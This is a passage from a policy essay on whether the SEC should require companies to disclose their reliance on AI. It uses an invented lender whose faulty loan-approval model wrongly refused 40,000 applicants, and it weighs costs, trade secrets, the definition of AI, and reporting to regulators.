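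The half-yearly proposal met strong resistance. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups representing financial advisers and investment professionals warned it would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 people sent comments, 99% of them opposed. Keep It Quarterly campaigns against the change and encourages people to comment, so the percentage is a poor measure of general opinion.

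The SEC's plan to drop its climate rules, set out in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), is a further obstacle, because the agency would have some trouble explaining why there should be specific rules for AI but not for climate.

### What one lender would report

The invented lender from the earlier example earns $400 million a year before tax and expected a faulty update to cost it $10 million. It receives 100,000 applications a month, and its model decides 85% of them with no employee involved. It rents the model from Company X, which can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Over two months last spring, the faulty update caused the model to refuse 40,000 people whom the previous version would have approved.

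| | Current law | Advisory committee | Strauss and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of decisions automated | Only if material | A description of use, but no percentage specified | A description of use, but no percentage specified |
| Supplier | The contract, if the business substantially depends on it | Not specified | Reliance on outside model providers |
| Error measure | A known trend, if likely to affect results materially | Not specified | How the lender tests and monitors, but no figure specified |
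| Fallback | Not specified | Not specified | How the lender responds to problems |
| Faulty update | Only if material | Material effects on operations or consumers | Form 8-K within four business days, if material |

Under current law, the lender might write, "We use machine learning in underwriting. Errors have occurred, and further errors could harm our results." Under the committee's recommendation, it might add, "We define AI as software that learns from data. Our audit committee oversees its use, and the software helps us decide applications faster." An investor would still not know how much lending would stop if the model failed.

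The researchers' version would reveal more. The lender would have to write about its reliance on an outside model and its plan for an outage. But it could comply with "We depend on third-party models and maintain contingency plans", which sounds informative and is of little use. A rule that specified the figures could produce something like this:

> In 2026 our approval model decided 85% of applications without an employee's review. We rent it from Company X, which can end the contract on 90 days' notice. To check for mistaken refusals, we approved 1,000 people the model would have refused. It predicted that 250 of them would default, and 150 did. Without the model, our staff could decide about 25,000 of the 100,000 applications we receive each month. From April to June, a faulty update caused the model to refuse about 40,000 people whom the earlier version would have approved. We restored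 that version and invited them to reapply.

An investor can work out from this passage of less than 100 words that losing the model would leave 75,000 applications a month undecided. Indemnify AI (2026), a company with a business interest in the subject, asked the SEC to go further and require management's best dollar estimate. If this lender's profit fell in proportion to its lending, it would lose about $25 million a month. The loss would be smaller at first, because borrowers would still be paying interest on older loans. A single dollar figure would not show the assumption behind it, so it may be better to require the number of applications.

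The lender can file the incident report only if it notices the problem. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies watch for statistically significant changes in measures such as approval rates, then ask lawyers whether they are material. If the lender normally approves 50% of 100,000 monthly applications, chance alone moves the rate by no more than about 0.3 percentage points in most months. The faulty update would have lowered it to about 30%, a drop the lender would easily notice.

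If the rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, comparing it with the previous month's rate will probably never raise an alarm, but comparing it with the original rate could raise one in the second month. The guidance would therefore have to specify the baseline. It would also have to allow for ordinary changes in who applies, which would often move the rate by more than 0.3 points at a real lender.

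### Objections to a new rule

The usual objection to a disclosure rule is its cost. Public companies spend $2.7 billion a year on filing their annual reports, according to a figure Atkins has cited. Writing 100 more words would add almost nothing to that, but measuring the errors would be expensive. If each of the 150 defaults in the lender's test cost $12,000, and each of the 850 good loans earned $150, the test's net cost was about $1.7 million. That is affordable for a lender that expected to lose $10 million from one bad update. A small lender could test fewer applicants, though its result would be less precise. Extra costs could also persuade some companies to stay private, which is the best reason to consider the limits on private companies and the filing rules together.

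Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the figures in the model passage. Nobody could copy a model from the share of applications it decides. Upstart has told investors how many variables its model uses and how many repayments it was trained on, apparently without giving away anything vital. Disclosing dependence on one supplier is more sensitive because it could weaken the lender's position in price negotiations. A rival that learned of the 40,000 mistaken refusals could also try to win those borrowers, which would hurt the lender but help the people it had wrongly turned away.

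Disclosing a flaw before it is fixed could help fraudsters. If the lender reported within four days that its model had stopped detecting forged pay slips, people would start submitting them. The cybersecurity rule lets companies leave out technical details whose disclosure would hinder their response to an attack, and an AI rule could allow the same until the company has fixed the flaw. This exception would not cover an annual error rate or the number of staff available as a fallback, because neither would help an applicant deceive the model.

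Defining AI is harder. The committee suggested letting companies write their own definition or adopt an official one, such as that in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, which would include quite simple credit-scoring formulas. If companies write their own, a lender could define AI as software that generates text and leave its loan approval model out of the report. In *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2025) asked why the agency should try to define an emerging technology at all.

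The rule could avoid the term "AI" and apply to any software that makes a large share of a company's important decisions without an employee's review. A borrower wrongly refused a loan is no better off if the decision came from a ten-line formula rather than a neural network. Such a rule would also cover models that companies do not call AI, though it would need to define "important" and "review."

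Peirce also asked why companies in different industries should have to make uniform disclosures, and warned that a question about board oversight could push companies to create a "superfluous" oversight function. Her warning about oversight is a good one, because a board could satisfy the requirement by assigning AI to its audit committee and having the committee hear a presentation twice a year. Supporters might welcome the push toward oversight, but an investor would learn more from the error rate than from the committee's name. Her objection to uniform disclosures has less force if companies report figures only for decisions they have automated, since a company with no such decisions would have nothing to report.

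A rule that asks only for descriptions would most likely produce more boilerplate. The annual cybersecurity descriptions are a poor precedent, since longer or more specific ones did not noticeably move share prices. Requiring numbers would help, but the SEC would have to define them. Otherwise, companies would choose flattering measures, as Presto did. Machine-readable labels would make vague answers easier to spot but would not make them more specific.

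Enforcement would also be a problem. Unless Congress changed the law, *Macquarie* would leave enforcement of the new AI section of the annual report largely to the SEC, and the present SEC does not want the section.

### Reporting to a government body instead

A company could instead report AI failures to an agency responsible for protecting the people they harm. In 2021, the US road-safety regulator ordered carmakers to report certain crashes involving self-driving or driver-assistance software, whether or not the crashes mattered to shareholders. A 2025 California law similarly requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither measure covers failures of a model that a lender uses to approve loans.

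A lending regulator that received such reports could require every lender to count errors the same way. It could also keep dangerous details confidential while the lender fixed the errors. If several lenders that rented the same model reported similar mistakes, the regulator could trace the problem to the supplier, which an investor reading one lender's 10-K could not do. The regulator could act on a small number of serious errors that no shareholder would notice.

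But confidential reports do not help investors, and they do little for the public unless the agency publishes them. Their usefulness also depends on whether the agency has enough staff to read them and enough independence to act on them. Companies would still have a reason not to look for errors, although an agency with the power to inspect could check whether they had looked.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs and hiring to the Labor Department, rather than in securities filings. The figures would partly show how much work AI has taken over, but not how often it fails or what the company would do without it.

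The two approaches can work together, as they do for mines. An agency would collect standardized reports of AI failures, and a listed company would repeat its own totals in its annual report. Investors would get figures that the company could not define for itself, and would know whether it had looked for errors. The agency could also order the lender to tell the 40,000 applicants it refused that the refusal was a mistake, which no securities filing can do.
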